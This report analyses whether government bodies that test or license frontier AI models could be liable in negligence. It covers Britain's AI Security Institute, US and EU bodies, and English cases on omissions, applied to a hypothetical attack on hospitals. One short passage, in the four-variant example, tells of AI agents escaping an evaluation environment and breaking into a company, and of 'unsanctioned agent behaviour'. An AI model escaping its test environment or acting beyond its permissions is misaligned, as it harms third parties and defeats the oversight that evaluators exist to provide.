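# Legal duties and liability of government bodies that evaluate or license frontier AI

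## The public bodies that test frontier AI, and the legal terms needed

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies that test these models, often before the developer releases them. They check whether a model can do serious harm or help people do it, for example by breaking into computer networks or giving advice on biological weapons. Most of these bodies can only test and report, but a few public authorities can also demand information from developers or restrict a model.

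Testing gives officials knowledge that the public does not have. If officials learn that a model is dangerous and keep it to themselves, and somebody is later hurt, has the government broken a legal duty, and can the injured person sue? Similar questions arise if officials wrongly reassure the public, approve a model they should have stopped, or cause damage during a test. No court appears to have decided a claim against a body that tests AI, so lawyers have to argue from cases about police forces, building inspectors, financial regulators and other public bodies. Most of the answers are therefore predictions, and some are much more certain than others.

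An evaluator is a body that tests models, whether or not it can stop a release. A licensing body is one whose approval a developer needs, or that can block or restrict a model. Dangerous-capability information means test results, incident reports or any other knowledge showing that a model can do serious harm or help people do it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its main job is to test new models before and after release, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). AISI says it has over 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before deployment.

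AISI is a directorate, a part of a government department. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the Prime Minister divided that department's work among other departments and moved AISI to the centre of government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). AISI has no separate existence in law, so a person who wanted to sue over something it did would sue the government.

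AISI's purpose also matters, because judges deciding whether a public body owes a duty to an individual look at whom the body exists to serve. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, told Parliament in April 2026 that AISI's role is to build up evidence on AI risks to inform government decisions (*Artificial Intelligence*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). That sounds like a body that advises ministers, and a hospital or a bank would struggle to argue that such a body had undertaken to protect it. But in a March 2026 answer, also on Parallel Parliament, Narayan described the institute as working with companies "to assess and manage the potential risks". Managing a risk involves more than studying it, so a claimant's lawyer would use that word to argue that AISI's role goes beyond advising ministers.

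AISI has no legal power over developers. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that developers deal with AISI voluntarily, and that Britain's regulators can neither test AI systems before release nor prevent a release. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government has not introduced a bill. As Rough notes, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, mainly against illegal AI-generated content, but they had made none by October 2026.

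### The access dispute of autumn 2026

Voluntary arrangements give AISI little guarantee of access to models before release. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. According to ITPro's article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

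On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the US government had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The next day Narayan said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

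Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. That figure matches the gap between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it is best read as approximate. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost all access. An earlier refusal, over Mythos 5.1, came about three weeks before Politico's story, and LBC attributes it to the White House as well. ITPro could not get a reason from Anthropic at the time.

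The episode bears on liability in two ways. First, a claim that a public body kept quiet about a danger requires that the body knew of it, and for some weeks AISI could learn nothing from its own tests about at least one of the world's most capable models. Second, AISI sees models only because developers and the White House allow it to, which gives it a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Nobody has shown that AISI held back a warning for that reason, but a power to demand access would weaken the incentive to do so.

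### What MPs want to change

The fullest official account of the British position is *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The MPs identified ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain access to models and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. They wrote that AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee disclosure of incidents "or action when public and company safety assessments differ". An evaluator that thinks a model is unsafe can therefore try to persuade the developer, but cannot stop the release if the developer disagrees.

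The committee recommends an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law, in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator would have the power to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence.

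Liability is the ninth of the ten gaps. The MPs judged the present arrangements for liability and redress inadequate. They want the government to create effective routes to redress for individuals and to clarify who is responsible along the AI supply chain, from the developer of a model to the business that uses it. In the Society for Computers & Law's account, these proposals concern private firms and the people they harm. The account mentions no proposal on whether AISI or the new regulator should itself be liable for mistakes. That is a significant omission if Parliament does create the regulator, because Britain would then have a licensing body for frontier models, and people harmed by a model it had licensed would need to know whether they could sue the regulator.

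### The American federal bodies

The US counterpart of AISI has changed its name twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its tasks were to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits a late-September executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI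 to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

CAISI's budget is about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Control over CAISI may be shifting. The Information reported in October that three of its senior officials would move to the White House, and a White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

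Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, added a second and more secretive channel. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. Models that meet the classified threshold become "covered frontier models", a term with no public definition. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, helps set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it.

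The Federation objects that nobody outside can catch an error when the same official sets the test and marks it. It proposes that federally funded research centres do the assessments and that the agencies still make the final decision. The secrecy also creates a legal problem, because a hospital that wanted to prove the NSA had tested a model carelessly would need to know what a careful test looked like, and both the benchmark and the threshold are classified.

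The order keeps to voluntary arrangements, so it does not require developers to get a licence. The US government still has other ways to stop a model. In June 2026 it put temporary export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which ITPro describes as effectively a ban on foreign users. So the agency that tests a model may have no power over it while another part of the same government does. A claimant would certainly raise this, because an evaluator's usual defence is that it had no power to do more than talk.

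### The European Commission and the American states

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal powers of the bodies described here. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can compel developers of general-purpose models to hand over information. It can also evaluate the models itself and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

The American states of California, New York and Illinois have also given public offices a role in overseeing frontier developers. These offices rely mostly on what developers tell them. A 2025 California statute requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives a comparable role to an office in the Department of Financial Services.

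| Body | Legal status | What it learns | What it can do with it | Is access compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Directorate of the Cabinet Office, without statutory powers | Results of its own tests, before and after release | Advise ministers, tell the developer, publish | No |
| CAISSI, formerly CAISI (US) | Unit of the Commerce Department | Results of tests under voluntary agreements | Advise other agencies, help with voluntary standards | No |
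| NSA under Executive Order 14409 (US) | Intelligence agency acting under a presidential order | A model's cyber capabilities, against a classified benchmark | Designate a "covered frontier model", for which the government then requests up to 30 days' early access | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Part of the European Commission, acting under the AI Act | Developers' documents and incident reports, and its own evaluations | Demand changes; the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal | Yes |
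| State offices (California, New York, Illinois) | State bodies acting under state law | Mainly incident reports and other filings from developers | Varies by state; chiefly collect and summarise reports | Reporting is; California and New York give no right to test a model |

### An example: the attack on five hospitals

In a hypothetical case, a public institute tests a frontier model before release and finds that it can carry out damaging attacks on software that hospitals rely on. The institute tells only the developer, which makes a partial fix and releases the model. Criminals then use it to attack five hospitals. The hospitals lose £40 million in total, and patients die.

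The legal position changes with what the institute did, so the case comes in four variants:

- The institute stays silent. It has told the developer, and it gives no warning to the hospitals, the health service or the public.
- The institute reassures. It announces that its tests gave no cause for serious concern, and the hospitals put off their security work because of that.
- The institute could have blocked the release, and it let the model go ahead.
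- The institute's own test does the damage. The model gets out of the test environment and attacks the hospitals directly, with no criminals involved.

In its current form, AISI could be in any of these positions except the third, which needs a licensing body such as the Commission or the regulator that the MPs propose. The last position is plausible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal evaluation and broke into the machine-learning company Hugging Face, as Rough recounts, and AISI has published an account of "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5.

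The attack has a milder real counterpart. In November 2026 a cyberattack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that it was "enabled using AI tools", and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*. He inferred that AI was involved from the attack's speed and the nature of the activity. He may well be right, but that evidence is far from enough to identify the model, which anyone suing an evaluator over a particular model would have to do first.

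At the same hearing, Burnham read from a letter in which AISI warned him that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. That warning is too general for a hospital to act on. The institute in the example, however, knows which model and which kind of software are involved and, if its staff checked the developer's work, which part of the problem remains.

### The legal terms

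Negligence is the civil wrong of harming someone through a lack of reasonable care, and it is the most obvious claim for the hospitals and the patients' families to bring. In England and other common-law countries, they would have to prove that the institute owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused them a loss for which the law gives compensation. The claim fails if any of these is not proved, however badly the institute behaved.

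A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards particular people. A defendant is not liable for carelessness unless it owed somebody that duty. The institute might owe one to the developer that handed over its model, to the hospitals, to the patients, or to none of them. Many claims against public bodies fail because the court finds no duty. A defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the claim on this ground at the outset, and if the judge agrees, no court hears evidence on how good the tests were.

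Breach means falling below the standard of a reasonable body in the same position, given what it knew at the time. Telling only the developer about a flaw might be reasonable, since security researchers often report flaws privately first to avoid alerting criminals. Telling no one else looks much less reasonable once the institute's staff know that the fix is partial and that the release is still going ahead on schedule.

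Causation is the link between the breach and the loss. The basic test is whether the loss would have happened without the breach. If the institute had warned the hospitals a month before the release, some might have repaired their systems in time. Others lacked the staff or money to do so, or ran software that nobody could repair in a month. An English court decides such points on the balance of probabilities, so a hospital that can show only a 40 per cent chance that a warning would have saved it will normally recover nothing, rather than 40 per cent of its loss. A court may also treat a deliberate crime by somebody else, such as the attack on the hospitals, as the real cause of the damage, unless the defendant's job was to guard against that very crime.

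In this area of law, an omission is a failure to protect someone from harm that comes from another source, as opposed to causing the harm or making it worse. In the textbook example, a passer-by who watches a stranger's child drown in shallow water commits no civil wrong under English law, but someone who pushes the child in does. The institute that stayed silent resembles the passer-by. So does the institute that could have blocked the release, because the danger still came from the developer's model and the criminals' use of it. An institute whose own test does the damage cannot rely on the omissions rule. Public reassurance is harder to classify. The institute did not attack anybody, but if the hospitals would have protected themselves without its statement, the statement left them worse off.

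Immunity protects a defendant from a claim that might otherwise succeed. An immune defendant may have committed a legal wrong and still cannot be made to pay, whereas a defendant who owed no duty has committed no legal wrong. Immunity differs greatly between the two countries with the busiest evaluators. In the UK, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 opened central government to most ordinary negligence claims, so the argument in an English court would mainly be about whether the evaluator owed a duty. The United States government is immune unless Congress has consented to the claim. Congress gave broad consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, with exceptions. One exception, for policy decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgment, could cover much of what an AI evaluator does.

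A public-law duty is an obligation that a court can order a public body to perform. In England, the usual way to seek such an order is judicial review, in which a judge examines whether a public body acted lawfully. If a statute told the institute to consider warning hospitals and its officials never did, the hospitals could ask a judge to order them to consider it. The order might help a great deal before the attack, although the hospitals would first have to learn that there was something to be warned about. It would help very little afterwards, because breach of a public-law duty does not by itself entitle anyone to damages. To recover any of the £40 million, the hospitals would need a further claim, such as one in negligence.

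## The common-law rule on failing to protect others

The first obstacle to a negligence claim by the hospitals is the omissions rule, under which even an expert is generally not liable for failing to protect others from harm. If a private security researcher had found the same flaw in the same model and told nobody, the hospitals could not recover their losses from her, even if she could have warned them with one email. Under current English law, a public evaluator has no greater duty to warn than that researcher. The same exceptions apply to both, and an evaluator could fall within one by carelessly reassuring the public.

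Lord Hoffmann gave the usual justifications for the rule in *Stovin v Wise* (1996), a road-accident case in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Forcing people to act for others restricts their freedom more than requiring them to take care when they choose to act. A duty to rescue may also fall arbitrarily on one of many people who could have helped, and that person can fairly ask "why pick on me?" Lastly, people should normally bear the costs of their own activities, but should not have to spend money on the safety of strangers.

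### Private parties who know of a danger

The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 a student told a psychologist at the University of California that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they soon let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff. The student killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the person or telling the police.

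The duty came from the special relationship between therapist and patient, so knowing about the threat did not by itself create it. The court also held that the campus police, who had heard about the threat too, had no duty to warn Tarasoff because they had no such relationship with her or her killer. In *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980), the court refused to extend the duty to a county that released a teenager who had threatened to kill some unnamed child in his neighbourhood.

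*Tarasoff* therefore gives the hospitals little support. The institute has a relationship with the developer but none with the criminals, and it knows about a dangerous tool that could hurt thousands of organisations rather than a threat to one person. The reasoning in *Tarasoff* also does not depend on the university being a public body, since a therapist in private practice has the same relationship with patients.

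### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

American courts may soon have to decide whether an AI developer that spots a dangerous user must tell the police. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The company closed the account. According to the Associated Press (2026), it has said it considered alerting the police but did not. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

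The parents of a wounded girl sued in March. Victims and families filed seven more cases in April, and people who had been at the school filed another thirty on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's own investigators recommended contacting the Canadian police and that its global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that its head of global affairs took part in the decision or that public relations played any role in it. British Columbia has also sued, for negligence and for designing an unsafe product, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

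No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty. OpenAI is first asking the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

Even if the families win, the judgment may not help someone suing an evaluator. The families accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack, not only of staying silent, and their lawyer says the chatbot helps people plan murders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). A company whose product helped the killer is more than a bystander, and OpenAI also had a contract with the user and could read what she typed. An evaluator supplies nothing to the people who misuse a model and usually does not know who they are. The ruling would matter more to evaluators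 if a court held that reviewing the flagged conversations was enough to create a duty, because evaluators also learn of dangers by looking for them.

### Public bodies and private individuals

The leading English case is the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024). Early one morning in March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice and crashed. He tried to wave down other drivers, then called the police. Three officers came, put up a "police slow" sign and swept away the debris. After Kendall left in an ambulance, the officers removed their sign and drove away, leaving the ice untreated and the road open. About twenty minutes later, another car skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both drivers.

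An inquest jury found that the police should have stayed until the gritters arrived. A disciplinary tribunal found two of the officers guilty of misconduct and the third of gross misconduct. The judges called the failure a serious dereliction of the officers' duty to society, but they dismissed the widow's claim without a trial because the police had not owed her husband a duty of care.

*Tindall* rests on the distinction between making matters worse and failing to protect someone. A public body that makes matters worse will usually have owed a duty of care, but one that merely fails to protect someone is liable only where a private individual would have been. The hospitals' lawyers should therefore ask what claim the hospitals would have against a private testing company that had done what the institute did.

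Treating public bodies like private parties can also help claimants. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2018), officers arresting a suspected drug dealer on a shopping street in Huddersfield knocked over a frail 76-year-old woman. The lower courts thought the police were immune from negligence claims, but the Supreme Court held them liable, as it would have held anyone else who carelessly knocked her down. An English evaluator whose own test damaged a hospital could not avoid liability by citing its public role.

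There is also little reason to expect special rules for AI cases. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in 2026 that established principles can deal with harm from AI. According to Mills & Reeve's *UKJT issues final legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce expects negligence to remain the main basis for claims where there is no contract.

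### Why a power to help does not create a duty

A body with legal power to prevent harm is not automatically liable for carelessly failing to use it, as the House of Lords decided in *Stovin v Wise*. A council in Norfolk knew that a bank of earth blocked drivers' view at a dangerous junction. It had the power to get the bank removed and had decided in principle to do so, but it did not follow up. A car then pulled out in front of a motorcyclist and badly injured him. By three votes to two, the judges held that the council had owed him no duty of care.

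The reasoning depends on what Parliament chose to enact. If a statute provides that a council *may* remove an obstruction, Parliament has left the choice to the council. A judge who awards damages for not removing it turns that power into a duty, and adds a right to compensation that Parliament could have enacted but did not.

In *Stovin*, Lord Hoffmann left open a narrow possibility of liability where it would have been irrational not to act and the statute's policy required compensation. Eight years later, in *Gorringe v Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council*, he said he found it hard to imagine a case that would qualify. A driver had crashed near a sharp crest where the council had once painted "slow" on the road but had not repainted it after it wore away. The council had no duty to repaint it, despite its statutory duty to promote road safety.

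Even with a legal power to demand models, AISI would therefore not be liable to the hospitals unless Parliament provided for liability or the hospitals' claim fell within an exception. The same would be true of the regulator that MPs want.

### Failure to warn

The institute that stayed silent has an obvious weakness in its defence, because it only needed to send the health service a message, not repair anything or stop anybody. The closest English case on whether this matters is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police v Esengul Woodcock* (2025).

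Esengul Woodcock's former partner had repeatedly threatened her, and on the night before the attack he had thrown himself against her front door. Police officers told her to lock up and to ask her neighbours to be alert. At 7.32 the next morning a neighbour rang 999 to report that the man was lurking outside and would probably attack Woodcock when she left for work at about 7.45. The police sent officers immediately, but nobody telephoned Woodcock. She left the house on time, and he stabbed her repeatedly before a sergeant arrived at 7.46.

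A High Court judge held that the police should have phoned to warn her. He accepted that they had no duty to protect her physically, but thought the exceptional facts justified a separate duty to pass on a warning. The Court of Appeal overturned his decision. The police's lawyers had argued that a warning is one way of protecting somebody, and the judges agreed that the ordinary rule applied. Foreseeing the attack was not enough to create even the narrower duty to warn. The judges also refused to treat the case as exceptional, because so many other cases would then qualify that the general rule would mean little.

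Six months after the ruling, one of Woodcock's barristers was still writing about it as current law, according to the New Law Journal's *No duty to warn* (2025). The Supreme Court does not appear to have heard an appeal since.

The decision seriously weakens the hospitals' case. The police knew who the attacker was, who his victim would be, where he was standing and roughly when he would strike. The institute knows far less about any particular attack. An English court is therefore unlikely to hold that the institute had a duty to send an email when the police had no duty to make a telephone call.

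Woodcock's second difficulty was the trial judge's finding that she had offered no evidence that she would have stayed indoors if the police had warned her. Each hospital would likewise need evidence of what it would have done with a warning, such as records of how quickly it had repaired similar flaws before.

### Assumption of responsibility

Courts usually start from the list of exceptions in *Negligence Liability for Omissions and the Police* (2016), by the legal scholars Stelios Tofaris and Sandy Steel. The first exception is assumption of responsibility, where someone promises, by words or conduct, to take care to protect another person. The other person must normally have relied on the promise.

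Whether an emergency service owes a caller a duty can depend on whether it gave an assurance that people relied on. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a doctor rang for an ambulance for a woman having an asthma attack. It took forty minutes to arrive, although the service said in two further calls that it would be there within a few minutes. Without those assurances, someone would have driven her to hospital in time to prevent her brain damage. The court held that the ambulance service owed her a duty. In *Michael v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2015), a woman told a 999 operator that her former partner was coming back to kill her. The operator said only that she would pass the call on to the local force. A mistake in grading the call delayed the police, and the man killed her. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to two, that the police had given her no assurance on which she could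 base a claim.

Carrying out an official function does not usually amount to such a promise. In *N v Poole Borough Council* (2019), a council housed a family beside neighbours who for years harassed its two children, one of whom was severely disabled. Social workers investigated and monitored the children's situation. The Supreme Court held that the council had not, by doing so, assumed responsibility for protecting them from the neighbours. Testing a model is much like investigating and monitoring, so the hospitals could not rely on the institute's testing alone.

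The main obstacle to this argument is that the silent institute had no contact with the hospitals, just as the police had no contact with Malcolm Tindall in his widow's case. A minister's remark to Parliament that AISI helps to "manage" risks would not make up for that. A written arrangement to send urgent findings to the health service might, if hospitals knew about it and relied on it. A published policy of warning affected organisations could also create a duty if its wording were specific enough.

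The institute that gave reassurance is more likely to be liable, but it addressed its statement to the public at large. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), auditors had approved a company's accounts, and an investor relied on them to buy shares. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed the investor no duty, because the audit was not meant to help people decide whether to buy shares. Similarly, the hospitals would need to show that the institute expected them to use its statement in planning their security. A technical notice addressed to hospitals might be enough to show this, but a general press release about a model probably would not.

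An institute deals with the developer when it decides whether to block the release, and the hospitals may never have heard of it. It promises the hospitals nothing by letting the model go ahead, unless it also announces that they can rely on its approval.

### Making the danger worse

The UK Supreme Court held that, to decide whether a public body made matters worse, a court should compare the outcome with what would have happened if the body had done nothing. Comparing it with what would have happened if the body had done its job properly would produce very different results.

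*East Suffolk Rivers Catchment Board v Kent* (1940) shows how much this rule favours public bodies. A high tide broke a sea wall and flooded a farm. A public board with power to repair the wall worked so badly that the flood lasted 178 days, when competent workers could have ended it in 14. The board was not liable, because the farm would have stayed flooded if the board had done nothing. By contrast, in *Capital & Counties v Hampshire County Council* (1997), firefighters turned off the sprinklers in a burning building, and the fire destroyed it. The fire authority had to pay, because the building would have survived if the firefighters had left the sprinklers on.

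The silent institute resembles the catchment board. If the institute had never tested the model, the developer would have released the model without even the partial fix, leaving the hospitals just as badly off, and possibly worse. The hospitals can reasonably complain that the institute wasted what it had learned, but the farmer could make the same complaint about the board.

The best argument for the hospitals, and particularly for the patients' families, rests on reassurance. In *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust* (2018), a man with a head injury went to an emergency department. The receptionist told him he would wait four to five hours, although a nurse would have seen him within thirty minutes. He went home, collapsed and suffered permanent brain damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. The Supreme Court held that giving misleading information breaches an ordinary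 duty of care if it could foreseeably lead to physical injury, so the man did not need to prove a special promise.

The institute's announcement could fit that principle, because it misled the hospitals into putting off security work that they would otherwise have done. The institute would reply that a receptionist speaking to an injured man is very different from an agency addressing a whole country, and that criminals carried out the attack. Both are serious objections, and no case found for this report decides how far *Darnley* extends. The families of patients who died would still have a better claim than the hospitals, because *Darnley* concerns physical injury. Much of the hospitals' £40 million would be purely financial loss, for which English courts usually require an assumption of responsibility.

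If the institute could have blocked the release, the comparison depends on how Parliament wrote the statute. The regulator that MPs propose could delay or prohibit a release. If it did nothing, the developer would go ahead, so the regulator's inaction would leave the hospitals no worse off. If the statute instead required approval before every release, the model would stay off the market until the regulator approved it. The hospitals could then argue that the approval was a positive act that exposed them to danger. The regulator would answer that the true comparison is with a world in which it had never begun licensing models and the developer needed nobody's approval. *Tindall* does not settle this, and the cases it drew on concerned rescuers, road authorities and the police rather than licensing.

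### Stopping others from helping

Tofaris and Steel's list of exceptions includes cases where a defendant prevents someone else from protecting the victim. In *Tindall* the judges called this the interference principle, treated it as another way of making matters worse, and confirmed for the first time that it is part of English law. Under this principle, a body must take reasonable steps to help a person if it knows or ought to know that the person needs help and that it has discouraged or prevented someone else from helping.

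Tindall's widow lost on this point because the police did not know that Kendall had been warning other drivers. He had not told them, and to the officers he was simply an injured driver. The court did accept that their arrival had led him to stop the warnings and that this was enough for causation. In a comment published by their chambers, Doughty Street Chambers' *Tindall and another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (Respondent)*, her lawyers nevertheless welcomed the judgment as a change of direction from recent restrictive decisions.

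Woodcock's lawyers made the same argument a few days later, saying that the neighbour would have warned Woodcock if the 999 operator had not promised to send officers. The neighbour had told the operator that she could reach Woodcock only by going over, and that she did not really want to get involved. The argument failed. DWF, which acted for the police, reported in *Court of Appeal judgment handed down in Chief Constable of Northamptonshire Police* (2025) that the police had neither made matters worse nor owed a duty to warn.

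An AI evaluator could meet the conditions more easily than either police force did, because people who handle software flaws often ask each other to keep quiet until a fix is ready. Suppose the developer had drafted a warning to hospitals and the institute asked it to wait, or an outside researcher had found the flaw and agreed to the institute's request not to publish. The institute would know whose warning it had stopped. If the fix then proved partial and the institute did nothing more, the silent variant would become a plausible claim, at least for the patients. The request for secrecy might have been reasonable at the time, but the institute would have to withdraw it or give the warning itself once that became sensible.

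The same could happen inside government if, for example, the National Cyber Security Centre was ready to alert hospitals and the institute told it that there was no need. In *Tindall* the Supreme Court disapproved of a 1997 decision, *OLL v Secretary of State for Transport*, in which the coastguard had sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area while children were in difficulty at sea. The judge in *OLL* thought it artificial to treat two public rescue services as separate. The Supreme Court held that they were separate in law, so the coastguard could be liable for misdirecting the Navy. An evaluator that wrongly told another agency not to act would face much the same argument.

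In the variant where the institute reassures the public, its statement might also deter independent researchers who would otherwise have tested the model and published a warning. That would be hard to prove, since the claimants would have to identify someone who gave up the work and show that the institute should have expected this to happen. Where the institute could have blocked the release, allowing it does not by itself stop anyone from warning hospitals. It would be different if the institute's officials had also told another authority to leave the model to them.

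### Control over the source of danger

A body may also owe a duty because it controls the person or thing that does the damage. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), prison officers took a group of young offenders to an island, where seven of them escaped and damaged a yacht. The Home Office owed the yacht's owner a duty because its officers had custody of the boys.

It is uncertain whether this exception extends to dangerous objects and natural hazards. Tindall's widow argued that it did. The UK Supreme Court found no clear authority for her view but did not need to decide the point, because the fatal ice was 184 metres from the place the police had controlled, where Kendall's car lay. Her lawyers conceded, and the judges agreed, that an unexercised power of control cannot create a duty.

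That concession weakens a claim against the institute that had the power to block the release but did not use it. The claim would be stronger if officials had set conditions for the release, supervised the fix and decided each week who could use the model, because they would then have controlled the release to some extent. Even so, the hospitals would have to persuade a court to treat software held by a company like prisoners in an officer's custody.

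An evaluator without powers controls neither the developer nor the criminals. The institute that stayed silent and the one that gave reassurance may have had a copy of the model on their own computers, but the criminals used the developer's release to attack the hospitals.

### The case for a stronger public duty

The reasons for sparing private bystanders do not apply well to public bodies. A government institute has no personal freedom that needs protecting. It also cannot easily object "why pick on me?", since ministers set it up, and taxpayers fund it, to find this kind of danger. Lord Hoffmann admitted something similar in *Stovin*, where only the highway authority had the money, equipment and legal power to remove the bank. He still thought Parliament should decide whether injured road users deserved compensation.

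Tofaris and Steel argued that the special position of the police should be enough for them to owe a duty to anyone they know, or ought to know, is at special risk of personal harm. The police are the main body entitled to use force to protect people from crime, and citizens generally cannot protect themselves against violence, so people depend on the police in a way that they do not depend on a passer-by.

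The argument has not succeeded in the English courts. In *Tindall* the judges said that, whatever its merits, it could not be reconciled with *Michael*. Tofaris and Steel had accepted this and wanted the courts to overturn *Michael*. Woodcock's barrister at first relied on the special status of the police, but conceded at the hearing that this was not enough. If the argument fails against the police, who have powers of arrest and a duty to enforce the law, it is unlikely to succeed against AISI, which has no statutory powers.

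An evaluator has knowledge that hardly anyone else can obtain, which the police often lack. Hospitals cannot test an unreleased model, so they cannot discover the danger in time if both the institute and the developer keep quiet. This is probably the best argument for a duty to warn, but it applies equally to a private testing company or the developer's own safety team. A court that accepted it would create a duty for everyone with exclusive knowledge of a serious danger, rather than a special duty for government. Some of the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs are in effect asking for that general duty.

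Coercive power distinguishes public bodies from private ones. An authority that can stop a dangerous release, and that nobody can replace, has less excuse for doing nothing. This argument supports a duty on a licensing body but gives almost no support to a claim against AISI. However, the council in *Stovin* had a power and owed no duty to use it.

Public funding supports arguments both for and against liability. Taxpayers have paid for protection and might expect compensation when it fails. In *Michael*, Lord Toulson replied that setting up a public system of protection does not oblige the public to also compensate the victims of criminals whom the system failed to stop. The hospitals in the example illustrate his point if they belong to the National Health Service, because a successful claim would move £40 million from one public budget to another, less legal fees. His argument is much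 weaker against the families of dead patients, who would otherwise bear the loss themselves.

The hospitals depend on the institute only for information. They can repair software, keep backups and disconnect vulnerable machines themselves. Woodcock, whose violent former partner was waiting outside, could do much less, yet had no claim under English law.

Opponents of a stronger duty make two further points. First, bodies of this kind owe their duties to the public at large. The officers in *Tindall* failed in such a duty and faced a disciplinary tribunal for it, but no individual road user gained a right to damages. Second, judges should not set an agency's priorities. An institute with limited staff has to decide which models to test and whom to warn first, and a premature warning can tell criminals where to look. A judge who hears about one disaster years later sees the warning that would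 have prevented it, but not the competing demands and risks the institute had to weigh.

These points carry some weight, but they do not require courts to rule out a duty altogether. Courts already hear claims against overstretched hospitals, as *Darnley* shows, and can consider staff shortages when deciding what was reasonable. They could also limit the duty to a small group. Lady Hale, dissenting in *Michael*, would have made the police liable if they knew, or ought to have known, of an imminent threat of death or injury to a particular individual and had the means to prevent it. Whether such liability would make officials defensive is a separate dispute.

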